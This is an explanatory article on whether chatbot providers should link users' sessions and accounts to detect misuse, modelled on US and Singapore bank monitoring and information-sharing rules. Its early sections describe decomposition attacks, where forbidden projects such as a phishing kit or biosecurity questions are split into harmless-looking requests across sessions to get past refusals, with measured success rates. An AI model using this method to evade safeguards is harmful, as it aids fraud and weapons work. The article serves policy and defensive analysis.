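# Linking chatbot users' requests across sessions and accounts: the banking comparison and the limits set by privacy law

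## Why link a user's chatbot sessions, and why compare this with banking?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer questions, write text and code and, when they run as agents, carry out tasks on a computer. AI providers, the companies that operate these chatbots, forbid certain uses, including weapon-making, malware and fraud. They enforce these rules by training the model to refuse and by using separate software to screen its inputs and outputs. Much of this screening covers one conversation at a time. Linking means working out which conversations come from the same person or group, so that the provider can judge them together. A handful of lawyers, analysts and former industry employees have argued for something like this by pointing to banks, which must watch their customers' accounts for signs of crime and report what they find to the government.

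### Requests that look innocent one at a time

A session is one conversation with a chatbot or one run of an agent. The model normally has no access to a user's other sessions, so someone who wants something it would refuse to make can ask for the parts in separate sessions and put them together afterwards.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much it helps an attacker to split up a forbidden project. They broke two projects into steps: a Molotov cocktail and a phishing kit (a fake login page plus the email that lures a victim to it). The phishing steps looked like ordinary office work, such as migrating a website, drafting a password-reset email and cleaning up demo content. They gave the same steps to nine models in three ways: all in one prompt, one after another in a single conversation, or each in a fresh session. An attack succeeded if the collected outputs covered at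 least half of a checklist for the finished product. The average success rate over 1,080 runs was 18.7% for the single prompt, 26% within one conversation and 37.4% across separate sessions. The rise from 26% to 37.4% is the relevant one for linking, because the steps stayed the same and only the shared history was removed. These are averages, though, and splitting the work made no meaningful difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4.

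The gap was much wider on harder material. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, imagined an attacker who owns a weak model that will answer anything and who can also query a strong model that refuses dangerous requests. The weak model breaks a dangerous question into harmless-looking sub-questions, sends those to the strong model, and composes a final answer from the replies. What the attacker gains is the "misuse uplift",

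$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T),$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of a set of tasks $T$ that the attacker completes with the strong model's help and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share the weak model completes alone. The researchers kept only questions that weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs, so that any real success had to come from the strong model. On fifty biosecurity questions, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly, since it refused nearly all of them. When the attacker split the questions, the figure was 45.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 3.0% to 41.6%. A model that refused little in the first place had little to lose: o3-mini moved from 77.7% to 82.0%.

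Brown and colleagues also examined where the prompts fall in a small model's internal representations. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a refusal, were close to the refused questions. The sub-questions were mostly among questions that models answer, which makes them hard to catch with any filter that checks each prompt on its own.

Both experiments provide more evidence about getting past refusals than about the damage that follows. Brown and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which are much easier to answer correctly than a pathogen is to grow. People also knew how to make Molotov cocktails decades before chatbots existed.

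There is also evidence from actual misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could be ordinary work or part of an attack depending on context. When the models refused one Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests for malicious code, the developer asked for building blocks instead and reworked the same code over many conversations. OpenAI says it therefore looks for patterns of behaviour rather than relying on isolated exchanges. It also found no evidence at the time that its models had given such people new offensive capabilities. That finding is now out of date, since Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes individuals who used Claude to sustain attacks on many victims at once, which a year earlier would have taken a team of skilled operators.

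Brown and colleagues open with a different case, the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. According to *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a New York Times article that The Star reprinted in March 2026, the driver had asked ChatGPT five days earlier about the explosive Tannerite, including how much he could legally buy and what calibre of gun would set it off. He also asked which phones he could activate without giving personal information. The example is awkward because neither account indicates that he divided his questions to evade a filter. If he asked them all in one conversation, a better check of that conversation might have been enough.

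### Three levels of linkage

Linkage means deciding that two sessions, or two accounts, belong to the same person or group. An account is the registration a person uses to log in or a business uses to send requests. Cross-session aggregation means combining the evidence from linked sessions before judging whether there is misuse. A provider can get either step wrong even if it gets the other right. Linkage has three levels, which differ considerably in how difficult and how intrusive they are.

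1. **Sessions within one account.** The login supplies the link, so the provider has nothing to infer. Isak and Dressman work at this level. They combine evidence under a single user ID, assume that the attacker does not spread out over several accounts, and leave the harder case to future work.

2. **Accounts within one company.** Here the provider has to infer the link from traces. OpenAI found a cluster of Korean-language accounts that each stuck to one job, such as configuring VPN servers or converting a browser extension, so that a complete reading of any one of them would have revealed rather little. Many of the accounts were active in the same narrow time windows. Inferences like this can be wrong, and a wrong one merges the records of strangers.

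3. **Users across companies.** OpenAI reports that an influence operation exposed by Anthropic was the work of an actor OpenAI had itself disrupted the year before. It made the connection from what Anthropic had published. Another group asked ChatGPT how to automate more of its phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model.

If a provider links requests only at the first level, a user can easily evade it by opening another account. ASIS International reports that the person who killed eight people at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 did so after OpenAI banned the first account. Linking at the second level closes this gap but not the one at the third level.

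### The comparison and the people who make it

US banks must report cash transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day. A customer with $12,000 in cash could deposit $4,000 at each of three branches, and a clerk who looked at each deposit alone would have nothing to report, so the bank has to add the deposits up. By the same reasoning, a chatbot provider that examines each session alone will miss a person who requests the parts of a phishing kit in separate sessions.

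The banking comparison makes a strong case for aggregation, because harm that lies in a combination of requests can't be found by inspecting each one separately. But a bank only has to add up dollar amounts, while a chatbot provider has to judge whether a login page, a mailing script and a list of addresses amount to a phishing kit or a small shop's newsletter. The closer counterpart in banking is probably the suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report that a bank must file with the US Treasury when it suspects a crime, since that also requires judgement.

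The first proposals to apply bank rules to AI were about identifying customers and did not involve reading what users typed. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) used banks' duty to verify their customers as a model for companies that sell computing power. In January 2024, GZERO Media reported, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies collect customer information as banks do.

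*Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, takes two American laws as models. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to keep records of customers and transactions and to report some of them. A separate law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find but does not oblige them to look for it. De Mello Barreto sees a flaw in copying only the second law, because a company that must report whatever it finds may choose not to look. The commentary also argues for extending monitoring beyond a single company, since people banned by one provider can move to another or use several models from the start. In the monitoring regime it sketches, automated systems would scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons, and providers would have to delete the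 data after a fixed period unless a warrant preserved it.

Tim Marple, formerly of OpenAI's investigations team, wants lawmakers to make chatbot companies file suspicious activity reports. Marple told the New York Times, in the article The Star reprinted, that the police, not company employees, should decide which threats are credible. Marple added that companies have a motive to stay quiet, because a report can reveal how their product contributed to the danger.

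The fullest scheme is set out by a crime analyst in *Regulating tech companies like banks* (Wheeler, 2026). It would have providers identify customers who use their models at scale through a programming interface, monitor for listed kinds of misuse (malware, weapons, fraud, child abuse material) and send "suspicious usage reports" to a central agency, whose examiners would test the monitoring. Wheeler cares most about what the state punishes. Regulators fine a bank for having an inadequate programme for catching money launderers, not for letting a single launderer through. TD Bank paid $1.3 billion in 2024, while California's AI safety law caps fines at $1 million. Wheeler concedes that nobody can monitor a model that runs on its user's own machine.

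Kitzes (2025), then a law student, goes further still in *How Proactive Digital Detection Is the New Frontline Against Financial Crime*, proposing "AI-SARs" on behaviour that suggests grooming or coercion, identity checks for every user, and closer scrutiny of anyone a platform has flagged. A provider looking for Kitzes's "concerning conversations" would end up watching far more people than one looking for de Mello Barreto's bioweapons threats, and the shared comparison with banking hides this difference. These writers also say little about linkage itself, although the identity checks that Wheeler and Kitzes want would make it much easier.

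### Four separate acts

Banks keep records, link them, report to the state and sometimes share information with one another. These four practices are separable, and a good argument for one may not support another, but people who compare chatbots with banks tend to group them together.

**Keeping records** comes first, because a provider cannot link sessions it has not stored. Storing chats creates a risk even if nobody analyses them, and the case for keeping them has to outweigh that risk. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group, argues that if a company stores a lot of data about its users, police and private litigants will eventually demand it. It worries more about bulk demands, such as an order to identify everyone who typed a certain phrase, than about a warrant for one suspect's chats. It wants companies to minimise what law enforcement can reach, and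 it warns that people who fear exposure will stop asking about things like abortion pills or how to leave an abusive partner. Bank records can be revealing too, but few people discuss such private matters with their bank.

**Linking** needs evidence that combined sessions reveal misuse that single sessions do not, and that the method rarely flags innocent users. A provider that links sessions does not have to report what it finds to anyone, since it can close the account instead. Among civil liberties groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has come closest to objecting to linking itself. With two partner organisations, it wrote a model bill that, as EPIC describes it, limits the use of chat content to profile users. Members of Congress introduced a federal version, the People-First Chatbot Act, in July 2026, according to EPIC (2026). A running record of one user's suspicious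 requests is a profile in the ordinary sense, so a broad reading of that limit would cover even the first level of linkage.

Reporting a user to the state can lead to a police visit rather than just a lost account, and it has drawn most of the criticism. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, told the New York Times that a legal duty to report could turn companies into agents of the government and make their searches unconstitutional. Mike German, a former FBI agent, doubted that the police could use a flood of reports. The Lethbridge Herald's *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) quotes the Canadian law professor Emily Laidlaw, who called reporting every suspicion "just not workable".

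The most direct criticism of the bank comparison comes from another Canadian law professor, Diab, in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* Diab argues that a bank detects a possible crime in its own transactions, while a chatbot company would have to interpret language and predict what someone will do. People also use chatbots to write crime novels and to vent. Professionals who assess threats rely on psychiatric history, criminal records and access to weapons, and the provider has almost none of that information. Some Canadians have suggested an agency that would sort the reports before the police saw them, as Canada's financial intelligence centre does with reports from banks. Diab answers that the agency would be working from the same incomplete information.

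Linking would make the fragments longer, which helps a little, but even a large number of linked chats would not amount to a police file. The objection is strong when applied to predictions of violence but much weaker when applied to malware or phishing. In those cases the provider can ask, as Isak and Dressman do, what the user has already obtained rather than what the user intends. Even then, a security tester may have collected the same parts as a thief.

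Some proposals are much narrower than a bank-style duty. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 998 and 911* summarises a framework from New York University's Center on Tech Policy. Under this framework, providers would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence after human review, but would have no general duty to monitor. Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots* reports that Canada's government introduced a bill in June 2026 that would require chatbot services to be open about their thresholds for reporting in a crisis.

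**Sharing with competitors** is meant to catch offenders who move between companies. FinCEN's *Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* describes a safe harbour that protects American banks from liability when they share information about possible money laundering or terrorist financing. (FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, is the Treasury bureau that receives banks' reports.) AI providers already pass some intelligence to industry partners voluntarily, and *AI Integrity* (2026) calls for a government-backed centre where frontier developers, data centre operators and national security agencies would exchange information about threats. Providers can share a description of an attack without naming anyone. But to catch a banned customer who signs up with another provider, they would have to exchange information that identifies the person, which is linkage at the third level.

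## How do banks add up transactions across accounts and time?

American banks add up a person's cash deposits and cash withdrawals each day and file a currency transaction report (CTR) if either total exceeds $10,000, whether or not anyone suspects a crime. Bank staff also judge whether a pattern of transactions looks criminal enough for a suspicious activity report (SAR).

### Identifying the customer

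A bank can't total one person's transactions until it knows which ones belong to that person. Section 1020.220 of title 31 of the federal regulations requires a bank to collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number from each person who opens an account, and then to verify the person's identity. For most Americans the number is a Social Security number. People can share a name or change address, but their number rarely changes, so a bank can use it to connect a customer's checking account in Ohio with a savings account the customer opens at the same bank in Florida six years later. The bank hardly has to infer anything. OpenAI had to rely on much weaker evidence, such as hours of activity, when it grouped the Korean-language accounts.

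The person who hands over the cash may not be the account holder, so the bank checks identity again when a transaction is large enough to require a currency transaction report (CTR). It must record the number of the driver's licence or other document it relied on. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) prohibits a bank from writing only "known customer" on the report.

One person can control several companies, so banks also identify the people who own or control a business customer. Until this year, they had to do so every time the business opened another account. NCUA's *FinCEN Order Amends Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026) explains that FinCEN lifted this requirement in February. A bank or credit union may now check the owners when the business opens its first account and again if it later learns something that casts doubt on its records. Gayed (2026), in *FinCEN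 Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*, reports that FinCEN proposed on November 19 to write this relief into the rules permanently.

### One day's cash

The rule for adding up cash is section 1010.313, which takes up two short paragraphs in eCFR's *Aggregation* (eCFR is the government's continuously updated online edition of the regulations). For a person $p$, a bank $b$ and a business day $d$, the bank computes

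$$C_{\text{in}}(p,b,d) = \sum_{i} x_i ,$$

where the $x_i$ are all the cash deposits that it knows to be by or on behalf of $p$, at any of its branches in the United States, on that day. It computes $C_{\text{out}}$ for withdrawals in the same way. If either total is more than $10,000, the bank has to file a CTR, for which it has 15 days.

Suppose a customer deposits $4,000 at a branch near home, $4,000 at another near work and $3,500 at a third, all on one Tuesday. No teller has seen more than $4,000, but the total is $11,500 and the bank must report it. Small changes to the pattern alter the result:

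| Cash deposits by one customer | Total that counts | CTR? |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000, $4,000 and $3,500 at three branches of one bank on a Tuesday | $11,500 | Yes |
| $6,000 on Saturday and $5,000 on Monday, at one bank | $11,000 on Monday | Yes |
| $9,000 on each of four business days, at one bank | $9,000 on each day | No |
| $4,000 at each of three different banks on one day | $4,000 at each bank | No |

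The weekend deposits count together because a bank treats money that arrives at night, over a weekend or on a holiday as received on the next business day. Banks do not add deposits to withdrawals, so a customer who pays in $6,000 and takes out $6,000 on the same day does not trigger a report. If two employees each deposit $6,000 of a restaurant's takings, the bank adds the deposits together because both are made on behalf of the restaurant.

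These rules depend on what the bank knows. FinCEN once ruled that a licensed company had to file a CTR because it knew about two transactions by the same customer, even though a different agent had handled each one and neither agent knew about the other's. On its own, a knowledge condition would reward a bank for keeping its branches' records separate. De Mello Barreto has a similar worry about AI companies that must report misuse only if they find it. Regulators close most of this gap through banks' anti-money-laundering programmes, which examiners check. In answers to frequently asked questions, FinCEN (2025) and four other federal agencies state that a bank should design its programme to detect customers who split up their cash.

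Some customers would trigger a report nearly every day for innocent reasons. eCFR's *Reports Required To Be Made By Banks* therefore exempts some customers from CTRs, such as government agencies and companies listed on the major stock exchanges.

To add up transactions, a bank needs a verified identity, a common unit and a legal threshold. The identity determines which deposits the bank adds together, money is the common unit, and the threshold determines when the total matters. A chatbot provider knows which login sent a request, but often not who was using it, and it has no common unit for adding requests together. Two deposits of $4,000 make $8,000 wherever the money came from, but two different halves of a phishing kit are far more useful to a criminal than two copies of the same half. Isak and Dressman's checklists, which measure how much of a finished product a user has collected, are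 an attempt at such a unit. However, every product needs its own checklist, and a legislature that wanted a legal threshold would have to set one for each checklist.

### Splitting cash to avoid a report

Anyone who knows about the $10,000 threshold can stay below it, so Congress made deliberately evading the reporting rules a crime, known as structuring. Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, applies to anyone who causes a bank to miss a required report, or tries to, in order to evade those rules. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. According to FindLaw's copy of the statute, it rises to ten if the offender was also breaking another federal law or if the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

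The Treasury's definition of structuring covers cash transactions in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, by a person acting alone or with others. It therefore covers much more than the daily total does. A customer who deposits $4,000 at each of three banks may be guilty of structuring even though none of the banks has to file a CTR. Each bank sees only one small deposit and cannot detect the pattern unless the banks share information, which the law permits in some circumstances.

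Structuring differs from ordinary banking in the customer's purpose. Two customers might each deposit $9,000 on four days in a row, giving the bank identical totals. One has sold a boat for $36,000 in cash and splits up the money to keep the government from hearing about it. He has committed a crime, even though he got the money legally. The other owns a restaurant that takes in about $9,000 a night, and she has done nothing wrong.

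Banks had tended to file suspicious activity reports (SARs) as a precaution when transactions were at or near $10,000. Under FinCEN's 2025 answers, such transactions are not enough on their own to require a SAR. The bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer meant to avoid a currency transaction report. It may still use automated monitoring to look for deposits just under $10,000.

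Spreading a chatbot project over several sessions is not a comparable offence, and it would be hard to write a law that made it one. Most people with $12,000 in cash to deposit take it to the bank in one trip, so splitting it up is a little odd and is useful evidence about the depositor. Chatbot users open new sessions throughout the day, often just because the old one has become slow or cluttered, so a provider can infer almost nothing about them from the splitting alone.

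### From an alert to a report

The four deposits of $9,000 fall under a different rule, section 1020.320, whose present text is in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*. A bank has to file a SAR if a transaction "involves or aggregates at least $5,000" and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following:

- the money comes from a crime, or the customer is trying to disguise where it came from;
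- the customer designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements;
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation after looking at the facts.

The regulation sets no period for reaching the $5,000 threshold, so a pattern can build up over weeks or months rather than a single business day. The threshold only spares banks from reporting small sums, and some rules drop it altogether. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's parallel regulation, reproduced by the examiners' council FFIEC, requires a report for any amount if the bank has a substantial basis for identifying one of its own directors or employees as the culprit.

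The law does not prescribe the settings of a bank's monitoring software, but FinCEN expects them to suit the bank's risks, given its products, locations and customers. To see how a report comes about, suppose a bank's software raises an **alert** whenever someone makes three or more cash deposits of between $8,000 and $10,000 within a week. A café owner deposits $9,000 in cash at a different branch each day from Monday, June 1 to Thursday, June 4, 2026. On Friday, the software raises an alert about the café owner.

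The alert goes to an analyst, who looks for an innocent explanation. Until May the café had deposited about $3,000 a week, always at the same branch. If the owner had just catered a large festival, that would explain the higher takings, and the analyst would close the alert. FinCEN had encouraged banks since 2006 to document the reasons for such decisions, but it said in its 2025 answers that they don't have to. Leaving the reasons out saves work and keeps less suspicion on file about innocent people, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to find out how many alerts lead to no further action.

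In this case the analyst finds no festival. A teller remembers that the owner asked how much cash he could deposit "without the form". On Monday, June 8, the analyst concludes there is reason to suspect structuring and opens a **case file** containing the account history, the deposit slips and the teller's recollection. A more senior compliance officer reads the case file and decides to file a report. The **report** goes to FinCEN with the owner's name, the dates and amounts, and a written explanation of what seemed wrong.

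The bank must file a report within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may justify one. Under long-standing guidance to examiners, a software alert alone does not start this period, so in the café's case it starts on June 8 and the report is due by July 8. If the bank had not yet identified a suspect, it could take up to 30 more days, until August 7. When something needs immediate attention, such as an ongoing money-laundering scheme, the bank must also telephone law enforcement at once.

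The bank must keep a copy of the report and the supporting documents for five years after filing, in this case until July 8, 2031. It must also give the documents on request to FinCEN, the agencies that examine it and any federal, state or local law enforcement agency. The regulation treats the documents as filed with the SAR. A short report can therefore give investigators access to much more material than it contains. An AI provider under the same rule would have to keep the user conversations that supported a report and give them to the police on request.

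The owner may keep making the deposits after the bank has reported him. In October 2000 FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing activity at least every 90 days. If the first report is filed on July 8, the 90 days end on October 6, and the bank has another 30 days, until November 5, to file a **continuing-activity report** covering the whole 90-day period. If the deposits continue, the cycle starts again. Under the 2025 answers, a bank may follow this cycle or rely on its ordinary monitoring and report again when that turns something up. The answers correct a belief that had become common over time, that FinCEN's suggestion obliged banks to carry out a special review of every customer they had reported.

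The software added up the deposits in an instant, but a person who knew something about the café had to decide that they were suspicious. Congress had defined structuring precisely enough that the analyst knew what to look for, and the evidence was a handful of dates and amounts. Someone who reviews a user's linked chats for signs of fraud or bioweapons work would have much more to read and much less guidance on how to interpret it.

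### What the customer may learn, and what protects the bank

A bank may not disclose a SAR, or anything that would reveal that one exists, to the person it concerns, so the café owner will not hear about the report from his bank. If someone subpoenas the report for a lawsuit, the bank must refuse and tell FinCEN about the request. Government officials are under a similar ban, except where their official duties require disclosure. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), which the banking regulators also signed, justifies the secrecy on the grounds that disclosure could warn suspects, discourage banks from reporting, and endanger the people who file reports.

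Banks had become so careful about this secrecy that some were unsure what they could tell customers. The joint statement, dated September 2, 2026, explains that the secrecy covers the report and not the facts behind it. A bank may ask the café owner where the cash came from, discuss the dates and amounts with him, or tell him that it is closing his account because of suspected fraud. He may well guess that there is a report, but the bank is not in breach as long as nobody reveals it. Guessing does not help him much, because he can argue with the bank about his account but cannot correct a report that he has never seen and whose existence nobody will confirm.

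He can't successfully sue the bank for reporting him either. The safe harbour in the same regulation protects a bank and its employees from liability to anyone for making a report, even a voluntary one, or for not telling the customer about it. A bank that fails to file has no such protection and may have violated the Bank Secrecy Act. A compliance officer who is unsure about the café has good reason to report it, because a missing report could harm the bank far more than a mistaken one. If a legislature applied the same safe harbour and penalties for failing to report to AI providers, they would have the same incentive.

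### The law as of December 2026

Both thresholds are still in force. The $10,000 figure is about half a century old and does not rise with inflation, so it covers smaller and smaller sums in real terms. In June, a group of House Republicans wrote to FinCEN asking it to raise the thresholds for CTRs and SARs, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, reported in July that FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, said senior Treasury officials might act on this, though the bureau's pending proposal did not include it. NASCUS, the association of state credit union supervisors, lists no change to either threshold in its *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries*, whose latest entries date from September 2026. The October 2025 answers and the September 2026 joint statement explain the existing rules and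 do not change them.

The pending proposal, which FinCEN (2026) published in April, would let banks concentrate their monitoring on higher-risk customers and activities. The Federal Reserve followed with a matching proposal in July. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), the Federal Reserve would then focus its enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures, not on isolated or technical ones. Wheeler admires that regulators punish banks more for a bad programme than for missing a single criminal, and this change would move supervision further in that direction.

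Some banks temporarily have later deadlines. On November 24, FinCEN announced that someone had gained unauthorised access to part of its systems, and it took some of them offline. According to Newsroom America's *US Bank Regulators Pledge No Enforcement Over BSA Reporting Failures* (2026), FinCEN extended the deadlines for banks that were using a filing channel called Secure Data Transfer Mode on November 18, and the banking regulators promised not to punish those banks for late reports. The banks have until December 30, according to Constantin's *FinCEN hack* (2026).

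Reports from thousands of institutions go into one database, which supports criminal, tax and national security investigations, according to Otto (2026) in *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*. Investigators of that incident have found no evidence that the intruders reached the database, a FinCEN spokesperson told Greig (2026) in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*. A central agency for reports on chatbot users would be at least as attractive a target, and a breach could expose people's conversations as well as their bank deposits.

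## When may banks share what they know with each other?

When a customer spreads cash over three banks, each bank sees only its own deposit, and confidentiality and privacy rules limit what the banks may tell each other. Legislators have therefore separately permitted banks to share some information. This sharing is banking's closest counterpart to linking chatbot users across companies.

### Police inquiries in the United States

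Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the September 11, 2001 attacks, helps investigators find out where a suspect banks. Suppose a detective believes a man is laundering drug money but doesn't know which banks he uses. Under eCFR's *Information sharing between government agencies and financial institutions*, the detective's agency certifies to FinCEN in writing that it reasonably suspects the man based on credible evidence. It also supplies enough detail, such as a date of birth and Social Security number, to distinguish him from others with the same name.

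FinCEN posts new names on a secure portal every two weeks, and banks have two weeks to search their records. They look for accounts each named person has now or had in the past twelve months, and for transactions in the past six months. A bank replies only if it finds a match, and it reports the person's name, the account number or the date and type of the transaction, and the identifying details the person gave.

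Two federal financial privacy laws make an exception for reports that federal rules require, so the bank can answer FinCEN without breaking either law. It must not tell the man that FinCEN asked about him. It may consider the inquiry when deciding whether to keep him as a customer, but the rule does not require it to close his account. The detective has only a lead and needs a subpoena or another legal order to get the man's bank statements (FinCEN, 2025).

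FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 1,065 such requests, which named 6,883 people and organisations and covered 13,887 financial institutions. They produced 64,259 matches, more than nine per name. If every institution searched for every name, that would be about 96 million searches, with roughly one match per 1,500. This method links records across thousands of companies while sharing fairly little data, because each institution searches its own records and discloses only the matches, so nobody has to build a central pool of everyone's accounts. Police could ask chatbot companies to run the same kind of search. However, the method needs a name to search for, so it cannot discover a suspect whom nobody has noticed.

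### Voluntary sharing in the United States

Section 314(b) also lets banks share information with each other without a government request. The rule covers institutions that must run an anti-money-laundering programme and associations made up entirely of such institutions (eCFR, *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions*). A company that sells compliance services may set up and run one of these associations, according to guidance that Kenneth Blanco, then FinCEN's director, announced in December 2020 (*Prepared Remarks of FinCEN Director Kenneth Blanco*).

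A bank must register with FinCEN every year and check that the other bank has registered too. It may then share information to identify or report activity that it suspects "may involve possible terrorist activity or money laundering". This standard is low because the bank need only suspect a possibility, but it does need some basis for that suspicion. The recipient may use the information only to identify and report these crimes, to decide whether to open or keep an account or go ahead with a transaction, or to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act rules.

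In return, the safe harbour protects the bank from liability for sharing the information and for not telling the customer. The bank loses this protection if it fails to register, fails to check that the other bank is registered, or breaks the rules on using and securing the information. A customer may never find out that one bank turned them away because of something another bank passed on.

On June 12, 2026, FinCEN replaced its fact sheet on section 314(b) with one that interprets the permission broadly. The main change is that banks may now explicitly share information about suspected fraud. FinCEN reasons that fraud is one of the crimes whose proceeds people launder, so a bank that suspects fraud can share information without first finding anyone laundering the money, as Sidley's *Beyond AML* explains. The fact sheet also sets no limit on the kind of data banks may share, apart from suspicious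 activity reports (SARs). They may exchange names, transaction records, software alerts and device identification numbers while the activity is still going on, according to Sidley and McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026). The U.S. Treasury also lists surveillance video, IP addresses and signs such as several accounts with similar identifying information. An AI company trying to recognise a banned user under a new name would want some of the same data.

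A bank may also share information even if it has no reason to connect it with any of the recipient's customers, as the OCC's *FinCEN Guidance on Voluntary Information Sharing* (2026) highlights. (The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC, supervises national banks.) This lets a bank warn others about a fraudster before he reaches them, but information about a wrongly suspected person can also reach banks that had never heard of him.

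Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* notes that the guidance does not change the law. Daniel Stipano, a lawyer who spent more than 30 years at the OCC, told American Banker (*Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*) that the statute's protection covers money laundering and terrorist financing, not fraud itself. No court has tested the safe harbour, so judges might not accept FinCEN's reading. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, wants Congress to settle the matter. AI companies considering a similar arrangement should probably want legislation too, since a later administration could withdraw a fact sheet after the companies had shared their users' data.

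Even where the protection is clear, many banks make little use of it. According to FinCEN, more than 7,200 institutions had registered in fiscal 2025, but only about 1,690 mentioned section 314(b) in a suspicious activity report. About 65,480 of the 4.8 million reports mentioned it, or 1.4%. These figures understate how often banks share information, because they leave out cases where a second bank's information cleared a customer and no report followed. They still suggest that permission alone does not lead to much sharing.

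### Sharing the facts but not the report

American banks may share the facts behind a SAR with each other, because the secrecy of the SAR does not cover those facts. Suppose the café owner from the previous section applies for an account at a second bank. His first bank may send the second one the deposit slips, the dates, the software alert and its research on him. It may not say whether it filed a report.

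A bank may not deny having reported someone, because if banks could freely deny it, a refusal to answer would amount to a yes.

FinCEN's *Cross-Border Information Sharing by Financial Institutions and SAR Confidentiality* (2025) applies the same distinction to exchanges with foreign banks. A bank may share records even if a reader could reasonably infer from them that a SAR exists. It may also share analysts' work after removing any passages on whether the activity is suspicious. Two banks considering a joint SAR may discuss the report itself.

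That guidance covers sharing outside the section 314(b) safe harbour. It explains what the Bank Secrecy Act does not forbid, but it gives banks no immunity, and other privacy laws still apply. An exchange with a foreign affiliate falls within the safe harbour only if the affiliate meets the American definition of a financial institution with an anti-money-laundering programme and registers, as other participants must.

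SAR secrecy does very little for the customer's privacy, because it hides the existence of the report but not the underlying records, such as deposit slips, which reveal more. If lawmakers copied the rule for chatbots, a provider could have to keep its report on a user secret while remaining free to send the user's conversations to a competitor.

### Singapore's COSMIC

On April 1, 2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, launched COSMIC, which it describes in *MAS Launches COSMIC Platform to Strengthen the Financial System's Defence* (2024) as the first centralised platform for sharing customer information to fight financial crime. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Bill introduced to establish platform for financial institutions to share information*, MAS wanted the platform because banks could not alert each other to unusual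 activity, and criminals exploited these "information silos".

Six banks took part at the start: DBS, OCBC, UOB, Citibank, HSBC and Standard Chartered. They could share information on three risks in commercial banking, which Rajah & Tann's *MAS Launches COSMIC Platform for FIs to Share Information on Customers* lists as the misuse of companies and other legal entities, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons proliferation. A customer has to show several "red flags" before a bank may share anything. There are three kinds of message, and the grounds for sending them become stricter as the consequences for the customer grow:

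1. **Request.** A bank that sees red flags in a customer's behaviour asks another participating bank for what it knows.
2. **Provide.** If the signs are more serious, the bank sends its information unasked to another participant with a link to the customer or the activity.
3. **Alert.** If the bank's concerns are serious enough for it to drop the customer or turn the customer away, it puts the customer on a watchlist for all the participants.

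Under the plan Allen & Gledhill (2021) described, banks should check new and existing customers against the watchlist, and the COSMIC platform automatically passes significant networks of suspicious customers to MAS. COSMIC therefore links some customers itself, but it works with customers whom at least one bank has already flagged.

The law shields participating banks from civil liability and makes exceptions to Singapore's data protection and banking secrecy acts. MAS has warned banks not to base decisions solely on COSMIC information, according to WongPartnership's *Consultation Paper on the FI-FI Information Sharing Platform for AML/CFT*. This guards against one bank's mistaken alert leading several others to refuse the same business. Sharing is voluntary in the first phase, and legal safeguards protect the confidentiality of what banks share, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Financial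 Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023*. Customers may notice their bank asking questions, which MAS advises them to answer, according to The Asian Banker's *MAS launches COSMIC platform to strengthen financial system defences* (2024), but they cannot read the messages banks share.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) regards the results of the country's financial crime information-sharing network as encouraging. Fintech News Singapore reports that participating banks have filed additional reports and closed a significant number of suspicious accounts. Closed accounts are weak evidence of success, though, because banks also close the accounts of customers who look risky but have done nothing wrong. MAS acknowledges this danger and says it must be balanced against wider sharing. Over the next two years, MAS plans to include more large banks and cover more kinds of crime, according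 to Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026).

### The United Kingdom

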